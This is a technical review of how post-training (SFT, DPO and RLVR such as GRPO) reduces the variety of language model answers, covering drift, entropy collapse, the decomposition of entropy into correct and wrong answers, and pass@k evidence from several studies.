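In ordinary GRPO training, drift slows as accuracy improves. With groups of eight answers, a policy that is right half the time almost always produces both right and wrong answers, so nearly every group causes an update. At 90% accuracy, 43% of groups contain only correct answers and cause no update, and at 99% accuracy, 92% do. In the remaining groups, chance still determines which correct answers appear and get reinforced. Updates from other prompts can also keep changing the policy.

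Unlike a constant reward, a checker that passes half of all answers at random still changes the policy. The average update is zero, but most groups contain both passes and failures, so GRPO keeps making updates in random directions. *Rate or Fate?* describes such a checker as the neutral boundary between learning and unlearning. Its experiments with Qwen2.5-3B confirm that accuracy improves on one side of this boundary and deteriorates on the other. The experiments vary how often the checker is wrong, so they don't test the drift caused by finite groups.

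Without a baseline, a method that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one keeps updating the policy even when every answer is correct. Each sample still receives a reward of 1, so training reinforces whatever the policy happens to produce.

### Planning after perfect accuracy

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied such a method in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. Their model had to find a route between two nodes in a network of 100, where many pairs of nodes had several valid routes. They first fine-tuned a one-layer transformer on example routes, then trained it without a baseline, using a reward of 1 for a valid route and 0 for an invalid one.

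Training accuracy reached 100% and stayed there. To measure diversity, the researchers sampled 100 routes for each pair and counted the different valid ones. That count kept falling after accuracy was perfect, until the model gave only one route per pair. By then, further training was also lowering accuracy on pairs the model hadn't seen.

The decline after the model reached perfect accuracy is the strongest evidence for drift. Earlier in training, the systematic advantage of likelier answers could have caused some of the decline. Once every sampled route was valid, that advantage had almost vanished, but the random updates continued.

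Wang and colleagues also prove that expected diversity falls in this situation without the concavity condition on entropy. They assume that the model already excludes invalid steps and can set the logits for each combination of target and current node separately. Their measure is the KL divergence from an even distribution $U$ over the $n$ valid next steps to the policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\|\pi)=\ln\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{z_j}-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j-\ln n.$$

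Sampling noise doesn't change the expected value of any logit $z_j$, so it doesn't change the expected average of the logits either. The first term is convex (its curve bends upwards everywhere), so random changes in the logits raise its expected value. On average, the policy therefore moves further from an even distribution.

This result also covers the 90:10 split, where the entropy theorem doesn't apply. The step of 0.5 that slightly raised expected entropy also raises the expected divergence, from 0.511 to 0.516 nats. The two measures conflict because the divergence gives more weight to a rare answer becoming even rarer.

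A KL penalty kept many routes available but limited training accuracy, and a stronger penalty increased both effects. Q-learning, which trains the model to predict the value of each possible step, also preserved diversity when individual steps were rewarded. It gives all valid next steps the same target score, which protects rare routes but would erase any meaningful difference in how often the model originally chose each step.

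The paper's summary that diversity falls continuously without a KL penalty applies to this kind of training but not to GRPO, whose updates stop once accuracy is perfect.

### How much drift to expect in larger models

The evidence that isolates drift comes from two small models, the one-layer planner and the 1.7-billion-parameter model in the self-distillation experiments. Huang and colleagues offer less direct evidence from ordinary reward training. They compared runs with and without advantage estimation, which reduces the variance of the updates by subtracting a baseline. Entropy fell less with advantage estimation, although both versions eventually reached similar training rewards. They found the same benefit over 1,200 training steps with SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, an even smaller model.

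A suitable baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, so the comparison suggests that noise contributes to entropy collapse. But the SmolLM2 runs used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales updates, so reducing the noise can change the average step too. The SmolLM2 comparison also used only one random seed, which is a weakness in a study of chance effects.

The simple diversity formula gives a rough estimate of the loss for a large model. Suppose training without a baseline visits a prompt 20 times and samples four responses each time. The answers to that prompt lose about 5% of their diversity if each visit moves the policy a tenth of the way towards the sampled frequencies, and about 72% if each visit moves it halfway. Drift on a single prompt should therefore be minor unless individual updates are large. A habit shared by many prompts, such as a preference for formal replies, changes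 with every batch, but it drifts less per update because the noise averages out over many more responses.

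## How much answer variety is lost, and at which training stage?

Language models usually give much less varied answers after post-training. Estimates of the loss range from almost nothing to about two thirds, depending on the model, the task and the measure. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training both contribute, and either can account for the larger share. Most studies also count the disappearance of bad answers as lost variety, so not all of the measured loss comes from models ignoring distinctions.

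### Lost variety and excess loss

Suppose a reference policy answers a question correctly half of the time. It splits its correct answers among A, B and C in the ratio 6:3:1 and spreads the other half thinly over many mistakes. Two answers sampled from it differ 88.5% of the time. With a weak KL penalty, the exact optimum almost always answers correctly, still in the ratio 6:3:1, and two of its answers differ 54% of the time. Measured variety has fallen by 39%, with no excess loss. If training had instead produced a 95:4:1 split among the correct answers, two answers would differ only 10% of the time, and the further drop from 54% would be excess loss.

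Separating the two requires comparing equally rewarded answers before and after reward training. GX-Chen and colleagues made this possible by having a model choose between 1 and 2, with the same reward for either number. Studies of ordinary prompts rarely record the reward each answer would get. Many also measure from the base model, so their totals include whatever fine-tuning changed before reward training.

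### The first reports

The idea of mode collapse in language models became widely known through *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which the pseudonymous writer Janus posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2022. Janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the base model spread its probability over many numbers, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 also gave much the same noncommittal reply every time. Janus attributed this lack of variety to RLHF.

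That attribution was wrong, and Janus corrected the post. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 without RLHF, by fine-tuning it on human-written examples and on model outputs that human raters had given top marks. The best-known early example of mode collapse therefore shows that a model can collapse without reinforcement learning. Rewards could still be a cause, because keeping only the top-rated outputs is a way of selecting by reward.

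Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared training stages directly in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. On summarisation, RLHF reduced variety among repeated answers to one prompt and across prompts. Skobelev and colleagues point out that the same study found no meaningful difference in variety on instruction following.

Researchers later disagreed about which stage was responsible. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) list three explanations in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) blamed the reward step in creative tasks, while other researchers blamed DPO in storytelling and SFT in reasoning. Each group studied different tasks and models, so all three explanations could be right for their own cases.

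### How large is the loss?

Lost variety is especially easy to see in tasks that call for randomness, because no answer is better than another. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. The post-trained versions deviated from uniformity roughly ten times as much as the base models did, or more. Meta's instruction-tuned version answered "7" most of the time. The base models' most common answer was also 7, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have amplified an existing preference.

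The post-trained models also avoided repeats when asked for ten random numbers in a row. A random sequence usually contains about three repeats, and so did the base models' sequences. For every post-trained model, the most common number of repeats was zero. At 70 billion parameters, avoiding repeats made some post-trained models look more uniform overall than the base model, even though their sequences were less random.

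West and Potts then had the models play two games against an opponent that could see their probabilities. In hide and seek, the opponent always searched the model's most likely hiding place. In rock paper scissors, it played the move that beats the model's most likely move. The model's rate of losing therefore equals the average probability of its most likely choice. The table compares the base model with successive stages of Tulu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe. The "random" column gives the rate for a player who picks each option with equal probability.

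| Rounds lost | Random | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide and seek, 8B | 14% | 33% | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Hide and seek, 70B | 14% | 25% | 47% | 65% | 67% |
| Rock paper scissors, 8B | 33% | 48% | 51% | 58% | 61% |
| Rock paper scissors, 70B | 33% | 49% | 48% | 55% | 56% |

It is hard to see why a reward would favour one hiding place over another, so this comes close to testing what happens to distinctions that the reward ignores. However, nobody measured the rewards, and the base and post-trained models received differently formatted prompts. In a small contest with human judges, the base models also wrote the most original poems, while the post-trained models tended to write more pleasant ones. The poems are weaker evidence about ignored distinctions because annotators may well have rewarded pleasantness.

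In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 factual questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and grouped similar answers into clusters to measure variety. All ten answers fell into a single cluster on 1.0% of questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% with the instruction-tuned version. The average number of clusters per question fell from 9.26 to 3.58.

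Liu's main method groups answers by spelling, although he calls these clusters semantic. Two answers join the same cluster if they share enough pairs of adjacent characters, or if a chain of similar answers connects them. Liu also cut the answers off at 40 tokens, and short answers overlap more easily. On 50 of the questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens reduced the instruction-tuned model's single-cluster rate from 32% to 8%, while the base model's stayed near zero. The gap between the two versions is real, but the cut-off considerably inflates the headline figure.

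The figure also depends heavily on what counts as the same answer. On all 790 questions in TruthfulQA, 40% had a single cluster when answers were grouped by character overlap. The figure rose to 79% when Liu compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Under a stricter test of meaning, which requires two answers to imply each other, only 6% to 9% of questions in the 200-question subset had a single cluster. Liu argues that collapse is robust because it appears under every method. But the cluster counts for each question were almost uncorrelated (0.03) between two embedding models that he tested on the same 50 questions.

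Karouzos and colleagues offer the broadest estimate. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with published training data and intermediate checkpoints, on 15 tasks including summarisation, mathematics, code and fiction. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and measured variety as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The two fully post-trained versions kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety.

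Most of that loss was in meaning, while wording often became more varied. On a story-writing task, one version's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Although the post-trained models' stories resembled one another more, judges preferred them to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

The sampling settings may exaggerate how much the models had lost. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and ignored the least likely tokens once the others made up 95% of the probability. For a one-token choice between A, B and C at 60%, 30% and 10%, these settings would produce A 76% of the time, B 24% and C never. A model can therefore still hold a distinction in its probabilities when its sampled answers no longer show it. The base model used the same settings, so the comparison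 is fair, but the measured difference between the models might change at a temperature of 1.

### Fine-tuning or preference training?

Liu argues that preference training is mainly responsible for the loss of variety. His evidence comes from Zephyr, a chat model whose developers released the base model, the SFT version and the final DPO version. Of 200 questions, the number whose answers formed a single cluster was zero for the base model, three (1.5%) after SFT and eight (4.0%) after DPO.

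The average number of clusters, however, fell by about the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 at SFT and then to 8.01 at DPO. The single-cluster rate counts only questions whose answers all fall into one cluster. If two stages each remove a similar amount of variety, more questions will reach that point during the later stage, so that stage will look like the main cause of the loss.

Token entropy is better evidence for Liu's position. He averaged the entropy of the next-token distribution over each answer, using the ten most likely tokens at each position. The average was 1.175 nats for the base model, 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, so DPO removed more than twice as much entropy as SFT. He measured it along each model's single most likely answer, so it shows how concentrated the model's predictions are along that answer, and only indirectly how many different answers the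 model would give.

The Tulu 3 recipe further complicates the case against preference training. On the same 200 questions, the single-cluster rate was zero for the base model and after SFT, and 0.5% (one question) for the final model, after DPO and RLVR. The average number of clusters fell from 9.46 to 9.02 at SFT but rose to 9.31 in the final model, which did not differ significantly from the base. By this measure, SFT was the only stage of Tulu 3 that clearly reduced variety. Liu concludes from the contrast with Zephyr that the damage depends on the recipe. His data fit this conclusion better than his broader claim that DPO, rather than SFT, is the cause.

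Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, from two sizes each of Tulu 3 and OLMo 3. They measured the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. For most prompts, average similarity was already above 0.7 after SFT, and many answers read like paraphrases of one another. DPO and RLVR raised it only modestly. The ranking of prompts by answer similarity also changed little between SFT and later stages, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99.

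Both studies tested the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model after SFT, so different models can't explain the whole disagreement. Liu found about nine clusters in every ten answers from a model that Fortier and colleagues describe as strikingly repetitive. Much of this difference comes from how the studies measured variety. Two metaphors that compare time to a river in different words share few pairs of characters but have similar embeddings. Karouzos and colleagues found that wording can become more varied as meaning narrows, so the two measures can even move in opposite directions.

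The prompts also differ. TruthfulQA asks factual questions on which popular belief often differs from the correct answer. Fortier and colleagues used prompts already known to draw similar answers from language models, so high similarity was likely from the start. They also allowed answers of up to 2,048 tokens, compared with Liu's 40.

The most important difference is that Liu included base models in his comparison of stages, while Fortier and colleagues left them out because a base model needs special prompting to answer a request. Their result shows that answers are already similar by the end of SFT, but not how much of that similarity SFT produced. They acknowledge this and ran separate experiments on the base models.

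Studies that include the base model and measure something closer to meaning find losses at several stages. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) scores how hard each new answer is for a language model to predict from the previous ones. On OLMo-2-7B, this score fell from the base model to SFT, again after DPO and again after RLVR. The comparisons were preregistered, and all three falls were statistically significant on two sets of prompts.

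Karouzos and colleagues compared two versions of Olmo 3 that went through the same three stages (SFT, DPO and RL) with different data. SFT for the Think version used about 2.3 million reasoning examples from just two teacher models. SFT for the Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. A third group of models, RL-Zero, skipped SFT and DPO. The changes in the table are percentages of the base model's variety.

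| | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT removed the most variety in both full versions, while DPO removed between 4 and 23 points. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had little variety left for DPO to remove. The further SFT that produced Instruct restored about 40% of the variety that Think had lost, so SFT does not always reduce variety. Training on examples from two similar teachers narrows a model's range of answers, and training on broader examples can widen it again.

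The comparison doesn't prove that the number of teachers caused the difference, because the two datasets also differed in content and format. The RL-Zero result is also limited evidence that reward training preserves variety, because training that hardly changes how well a model answers can't be expected to remove much variety either. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the base model got 56% of problems right and the RL-Zero models got between 50% and 61%.

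In West and Potts's study, whether SFT or DPO reduced variety more depended on the game, even though the models, training data and measure were the same. In hide and seek, SFT raised the probability of the model's most likely choice by 22 to 26 percentage points, and DPO raised it by another 16 to 18. In rock paper scissors, SFT changed it by less than 4 points in either direction, and DPO raised it by about 7. No single stage is therefore likely to be responsible for the loss of variety in general.

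### Does the convergence begin in pretraining?

Fortier and colleagues argue that SFT mainly reveals a convergence that the base model has already learned. To test this, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five topics in the test. The model learned the format "[topic] is a ..." from the metaphors, but not what to compare the test topics to. It still developed a clear favourite comparison for four of the five topics.

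They then added one metaphor for each topic. When this was the metaphor the model already favoured, the model used it in 48% to 92% of its answers. When it was the model's sixth most common metaphor, the model used it in 1% to 12%. An unlikely metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no visible effect, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

SFT can introduce convergence as well as amplify it, although Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only amplify it. In their own experiments, the model learned to use the unlikely metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times in the training data. SFT datasets often contain millions of examples, many with the same style or opening phrase, so real fine-tuning has plenty of chances to introduce new habits.

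The experiments with base models support a narrower version of the claim. When the prompt only began a metaphor about time, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When "Sure! Happy to help." came before the same text, the model compared time to a river in 87% of answers. OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of answers. The answers converged less on other topics, and the most common comparison for nostalgia made up only 16% to 31% of answers. Giving the base models three familiar metaphors as examples also made their answers more alike, but examples about nature shifted them towards comparisons such as mist and seeds.

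The base model's answers thus depend on the kind of text it seems to be continuing. They can be varied in one context and conventional in another, so the model distinguishes between contexts. If fine-tuning leads a model to treat every request as one for a helpful assistant, its answers will become more alike even if the probabilities it would assign in other contexts survive. Comparing default answers can't show whether those probabilities survive, and so whether the lost distinctions can be recovered.

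This also matters for other studies that compare base and post-trained models, because part of the loss they measure may come from the chat format changing the context. The SFT model, given the same prompt format, is a fairer baseline for measuring the effect of reward training.

### Where variety holds up or exceeds its target

A change in variety matters to users only if they would notice it, so *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) counts the answers a user would not find redundant after seeing the others. This count is called functional diversity. What counts as different depends on the task. Two solutions to a mathematics problem differ if they use different strategies, and two stories differ if they vary in elements such as plot or genre. When language models judged answers by these definitions, their judgements had a correlation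 of at least 0.90 with those of human annotators, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for word overlap.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and GRPO for 1,000 steps, using a learned reward model. They report that functional diversity, averaged over every type of task except questions with a single correct answer, did not collapse and sometimes rose. This result shows that preference training need not make answers more alike. After DPO on WildChat, a collection of real user prompts, the average number of distinct answers to a creative writing prompt rose from 2.5 to 3.3 out of 5.

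However, the average combines large increases and large decreases. The table compares the starting model with two of the training runs at a sampling temperature of 0.5.

| Distinct answers out of 5 | Start | GRPO, WildChat prompts | DPO, UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 2.22 | 3.13 | 1.07 |
| Practical design problems | 2.02 | 1.18 | 1.00 |

With GRPO, answers to practical problems, such as tightening a door knob without a screwdriver, became much more alike. Variety in creative writing also fell, from 1.91 to 1.47, but the number of mathematical strategies rose. On questions with only one correct answer, the number of different answers tripled, from 1.19 to 3.55, so the model was making more varied mistakes. After DPO on UltraFeedback, a different set of prompts, the model gave only one approach to each design problem in the test.

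The starting model in the experiment by Jain and colleagues had already been through SFT and preference training at Meta, so whatever those stages removed was already missing from the baseline. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a further round of reward training, not the effect of post-training on a base model. This makes it better suited to studying what reward training adds, although Jain and colleagues did not compare answers with equal rewards.

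A post-trained model can also be more varied than the people it should resemble. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two answers from a model match and divided this by how often two people's answers match. If people split 60:40 between two options, two people's answers match 52% of the time. If a model splits 90:10, two of its answers match 82% of the time, which gives a ratio of about 1.6. The model is less varied than people when the ratio is above 1 and more varied when it is below 1.

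Two instruction-tuned Gemma models and two Qwen3.5 models answered questions from three large opinion surveys. Three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the smaller Qwen model's was close to 1. For programming problems, the ratios were based on the structure of whole programs and ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones.

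These results count against the claim that language models are always too uniform, but they compare each model with people, not with its own starting point. A model could lose half of its variety and still be more varied than people if its base model had been far too varied. A Gemma model could be less varied than people without having lost any variety in reward training.

Skobelev and colleagues also help explain why SFT can cut variety even when its examples are varied. With limited data, the fitted probabilities contain random errors, which raise the average chance that two answers match. If the right split between two answers is 60:40, but half of training runs produce 70:30 and the other half 50:50, the average split is still right. However, the average chance that two answers from the same run match rises from 52% to 54%. Systematic errors can have a larger effect, either raising or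 lowering that chance. On one survey, the well-calibrated Qwen model's ratio rose to 2.22 after a small amount of fine-tuning on human answers, then returned close to 1 with more data.

### Variety among correct answers

Karouzos and colleagues come closest to holding reward fixed on ordinary tasks. On six tasks with automatic checks, they measured variety among all 16 answers and again among only the correct ones. If a model had only stopped making mistakes, variety among its correct answers would stay the same. They then calculated how much of the total loss of variety also appeared among correct answers.

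| Task | Share of the fall that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57% to 64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On mathematics, more than half of the measured loss of variety came from correct answers becoming more alike, while on HumanEval most of it came from removing errors. The HumanEval result may understate the narrowing among correct answers, because an embedding made for ordinary sentences can miss differences between programs. The researchers also report that Think's correct programs were more alike in structure than the base model's, but the two scores they quote, 0.53 and 0.89, come from different benchmarks.

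RLVR would give all the correct answers in this comparison the same reward. In DPO, annotators or a judging model could prefer the clearer of two correct explanations, and SFT uses no reward. The figures cover all the training between the base model and the finished model, so they show that variety was lost among correct answers, but not how much of that loss reward training caused.

Selection also affects the comparison, because variety among correct answers can be measured only on questions that a model got right at least twice. The base model did so on fewer questions than the finished models, and probably on easier ones. If easy questions have fewer distinct solutions, the method underestimates how varied the base model's correct answers were.

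On GSM8K, the RLVR step for the Instruct model removed variety equal to 37% of the base model's total, the largest loss at any single stage outside SFT. A reward for the right answer does not favour one valid solution method over another. If ordinary gradient training still favours the most likely correct answer, the excess loss should appear at this stage. But the 37% covers all answers, and some of the lost variety must be mistakes that the model stopped making.

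A comparison at equal accuracy avoids that problem. On a set of algebra problems, the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the Think model with its written reasoning switched off both got about 49% right, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. This difference had a practical effect, since taking the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the Think model's by 7. The comparison can't identify the stage responsible, because Think had gone through SFT, DPO and RLVR and was running in a mode it had not trained for. It does show that two models can earn about the same average reward from a correctness check while one holds far fewer of the distinctions that the reward ignores.

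## Does falling entropy mean that distinctions are being lost?

Falling entropy does not by itself show that a model is losing distinctions that don't affect the reward. Entropy also falls when a model stops making mistakes, which is what the reward is meant to achieve. And a model can lose these distinctions while its entropy stays constant or rises.

The question comes up most often in RLVR. Training software usually reports the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over the tokens of sampled answers, and developers watch this number for signs of collapse.

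### Entropy collapse and covariance

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found the same pattern in every run that did nothing to control entropy. They trained 11 open models from four families with three reinforcement learning algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gains, as Cui and colleagues report. A simple curve fitted the results:

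$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b.$$

Here $R$ is the score on a validation set, $H$ is the policy's entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. With constants estimated from the first 36 steps, the curve predicted the scores over the next 200 with a typical error of about 1%. If the curve holds to the end, the score can't exceed $b-a$, which it reaches when entropy is zero. A fall in entropy from 0.5 to 0.1 nats would add $0.54a$ to the score, and a fall from 0.1 to zero would add only $0.11a$. Cui and colleagues conclude that a model gains performance by losing entropy and stops improving when it has no entropy left to lose.

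They also derive what makes entropy fall. If an update changes the logit of each token $v$ by a small amount $\Delta z(v)$, the entropy of the next-token distribution changes by approximately

$$\Delta H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\ln\pi(v),\,\Delta z(v)\big).$$

The covariance is positive when the logits of likely tokens rise relative to those of unlikely ones. Policy-gradient training raises the logits of tokens with positive advantages, so entropy falls when those tokens are already likely. Entropy also falls when training suppresses an unlikely token, and it rises when training reinforces an unlikely token or suppresses a likely one. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which explains why entropy fell steadily.

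*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) tested the formula on two sizes of Qwen2.5 trained with six RLVR algorithms. The formula correctly predicted whether entropy rose or fell between neighbouring checkpoints in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change.

The covariance formula therefore explains well why entropy changes, but it doesn't separate tokens that lead to different correct answers from tokens that lead to mistakes. The earlier policy gives the correct answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the wrong answer D a probability of 0.50. D is the most likely answer and has a negative advantage, so the covariance is negative, and ordinary gradient training at first raises entropy by 0.07 nats per unit of time. Meanwhile, the log-ratio of A to B grows by 0.075 per unit of time, so excess loss builds up among the correct answers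 even as entropy rises.

The formula is also a first-order approximation, so it leaves out the gradual fall in entropy that sampling noise causes even when the average update is zero. Clipping and rounding can change the covariance by changing which updates take effect.

### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Huang and colleagues split the entropy of a policy's answers to a prompt into three parts:

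$$H=h(\rho)+\rho\,H^{+}+(1-\rho)\,H^{-}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability of a correct answer, $H^{+}$ is the entropy among correct answers, and $H^{-}$ is the entropy among wrong ones. The term $h(\rho)=-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$ is the entropy of whether the answer is right, and is at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. The formula follows from treating an answer as two choices, first whether it is right and then which right or wrong answer it is. The total entropy is the entropy of the first choice plus the average entropy of the second.

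When wrong answers are more varied than right ones, improving accuracy can lower entropy simply by moving probability from the wrong answers to the right ones. Suppose a policy is initially correct half the time, with its correct answers split 6:3:1 and its wrong answers spread evenly over 100 different mistakes. The table compares it with four policies that training might produce. The wrong answers stay evenly spread in all of them, so any entropy loss beyond what the accuracy gain explains comes from reduced variety among the correct answers.

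| | Correct | Split among correct answers | Entropy (nats) | Excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 6:3:1 | 3.44 | 0 |
| Only accuracy improves | 90% | 6:3:1 | 1.59 | 0 |
| Correct answers also collapse | 90% | 95:4:1 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Collapse with lower accuracy | 80% | 95:4:1 | 1.60 | 0.27 |
| Order of correct answers reversed | 90% | 1:3:6 | 1.59 | 0.81 |

Entropy falls by 1.85 nats when accuracy improves and the policy loses no diversity among its correct answers. It falls by another 0.61 nats when the policy also collapses onto fewer correct answers. About three quarters of the total fall therefore comes from the intended improvement in accuracy, but a graph of entropy alone would not distinguish this from the loss of diversity.

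The policy that is right 80% of the time has almost the same entropy as the one that only became more accurate, but it has lost most of the variety among its correct answers. The last policy has exactly the same entropy as the one with no excess loss, even though it has reversed the original proportions. Even the entropy among correct answers, $H^{+}$, would not show that change.

In practice, wrong answers seem to be more varied than correct ones. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems, the entropy among wrong answers was usually several times the entropy among correct ones. Some of that difference could come from length, since a longer answer has more tokens that can vary. Yu and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging entropy per token, and compared right and wrong answers to the same questions. Wrong answers had higher entropy in all 12 comparisons,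 and the difference was clear in 10. This method can only use questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

### Does performance cost entropy?

The decomposition offers another possible explanation for the curve fitted by Cui and colleagues. Average token entropy splits in the same way, but without the $h(\rho)$ term. If right answers average 0.2 nats per token and wrong ones 0.6, a model that is right half the time averages 0.40 nats, and one that is right 90% of the time averages 0.24. Accuracy is then a linear function of entropy, and $e^{H}$ is also nearly linear over such a short range. Huang and colleagues think this accounts for part of the observed relationship. On this explanation, entropy falls because accuracy rises, and at 100% accuracy it would still be 0.2 nats, with the variety among correct answers unchanged.

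Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether a model has to lose entropy to improve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped sharply, recovered and then hovered around that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising and passed that of an ordinary run whose entropy had collapsed.

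So performance can improve without a lasting fall in entropy. But a model that becomes more accurate at constant entropy may still have lost some of its original distinctions. In the example, a policy that is right 90% of the time could have an entropy of at most 1.77 nats without producing new answers, and it would reach that maximum only if it gave A, B and C equally often. To stay at 3.44 nats, it would have to add new variety, either in the answers or in their wording.

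Jin and colleagues found no consistent relationship between entropy and performance across benchmarks. After training on mathematics alone, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy was −0.89 on a coding test, 0.63 on an instruction-following test, and between −0.15 and 0.42 on five mathematics tests. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) and *SCOPE-RL* (2025) both report that performance suffers when entropy is either very low or very high. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, describes some low-entropy runs as productive sharpening. It also describes a run that kept its entropy while its accuracy repeatedly rose and fell.

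Low entropy can still be a useful warning. Jin and colleagues found that models with lower entropy tended to give less diverse responses. In runs by Yu and colleagues, an algorithm called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, close to GRPO's 71.8%. But its correct solutions were less varied than those of any other trained model of that size.

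To measure that variety, Yu and colleagues grouped valid correct solutions by strategy, so that two differently worded versions of the same proof counted as one. They then calculated the effective number of strategies, $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy over the groups. Three strategies used in a 6:3:1 ratio give an effective number of 2.5, while a 95:4:1 ratio gives 1.25. Every trained model lost some variety, keeping between 84% and almost 100% of the starting model's effective number.

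These percentages can make a large loss look small, because the effective number of strategies can't fall below 1. If a problem starts with 1.2 effective strategies, a model can lose every strategy but one and still retain 83%. A figure of 84% could therefore mean a mild loss on problems with many strategies or a nearly complete loss on problems with few. The study also used a single random seed, and a language model judged whether the reasoning was valid.

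### Rare solutions and pass@k

If training makes rare correct solutions rarer, repeated sampling should reveal it. When a model solves a problem with probability $\rho$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-\rho)^k.$$

A problem that a model solves once in 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem. As training went on, pass@1 rose and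 pass@256 fell.

With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore took the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve and read the solutions that reached the right answer. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. They also found the crossover in coding, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests.

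Better accuracy alone can't cause this fall in pass@k, because raising $\rho$ on a problem raises its pass@k for every $k$. When average pass@256 goes down, $\rho$ must have fallen on some problems, mostly ones that were already difficult for the model. Huang and colleagues likewise conclude that moving probability from wrong answers to right ones can't explain the fall.

However, pass@k depends only on the total probability of a correct answer, so it does not measure excess loss directly. Two policies that are each right 90% of the time on a problem have the same pass@k on it, even if one splits its correct answers 6:3:1 and the other splits them 95:4:1.

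Falling entropy and the loss of distinctions can be linked through methods that several problems share. Suppose a common method and a rare one both work on easy problems, but only the rare one works on hard problems. Training raises accuracy on the easy problems mainly by reinforcing the common method, and the model then uses the rare one less often on all problems, including the hard ones that require it.

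| | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@64 before | Pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 50% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Hard problems | 5% | 0.5% | 96% | 27% |
| Average | 28% | 48% | 98% | 64% |

On the easy problems, both methods earn the same reward, so the shift between them is excess loss. The shift does damage only on the hard problems, where the reward would have favoured the rare method if the model had sampled it often enough. At a 5% success rate, 66% of GRPO's groups of eight contain no correct answer and so cause no update. At a 0.5% success rate, that share rises to 96%. The hard problems then provide very little training signal to oppose the effect of the easy ones.

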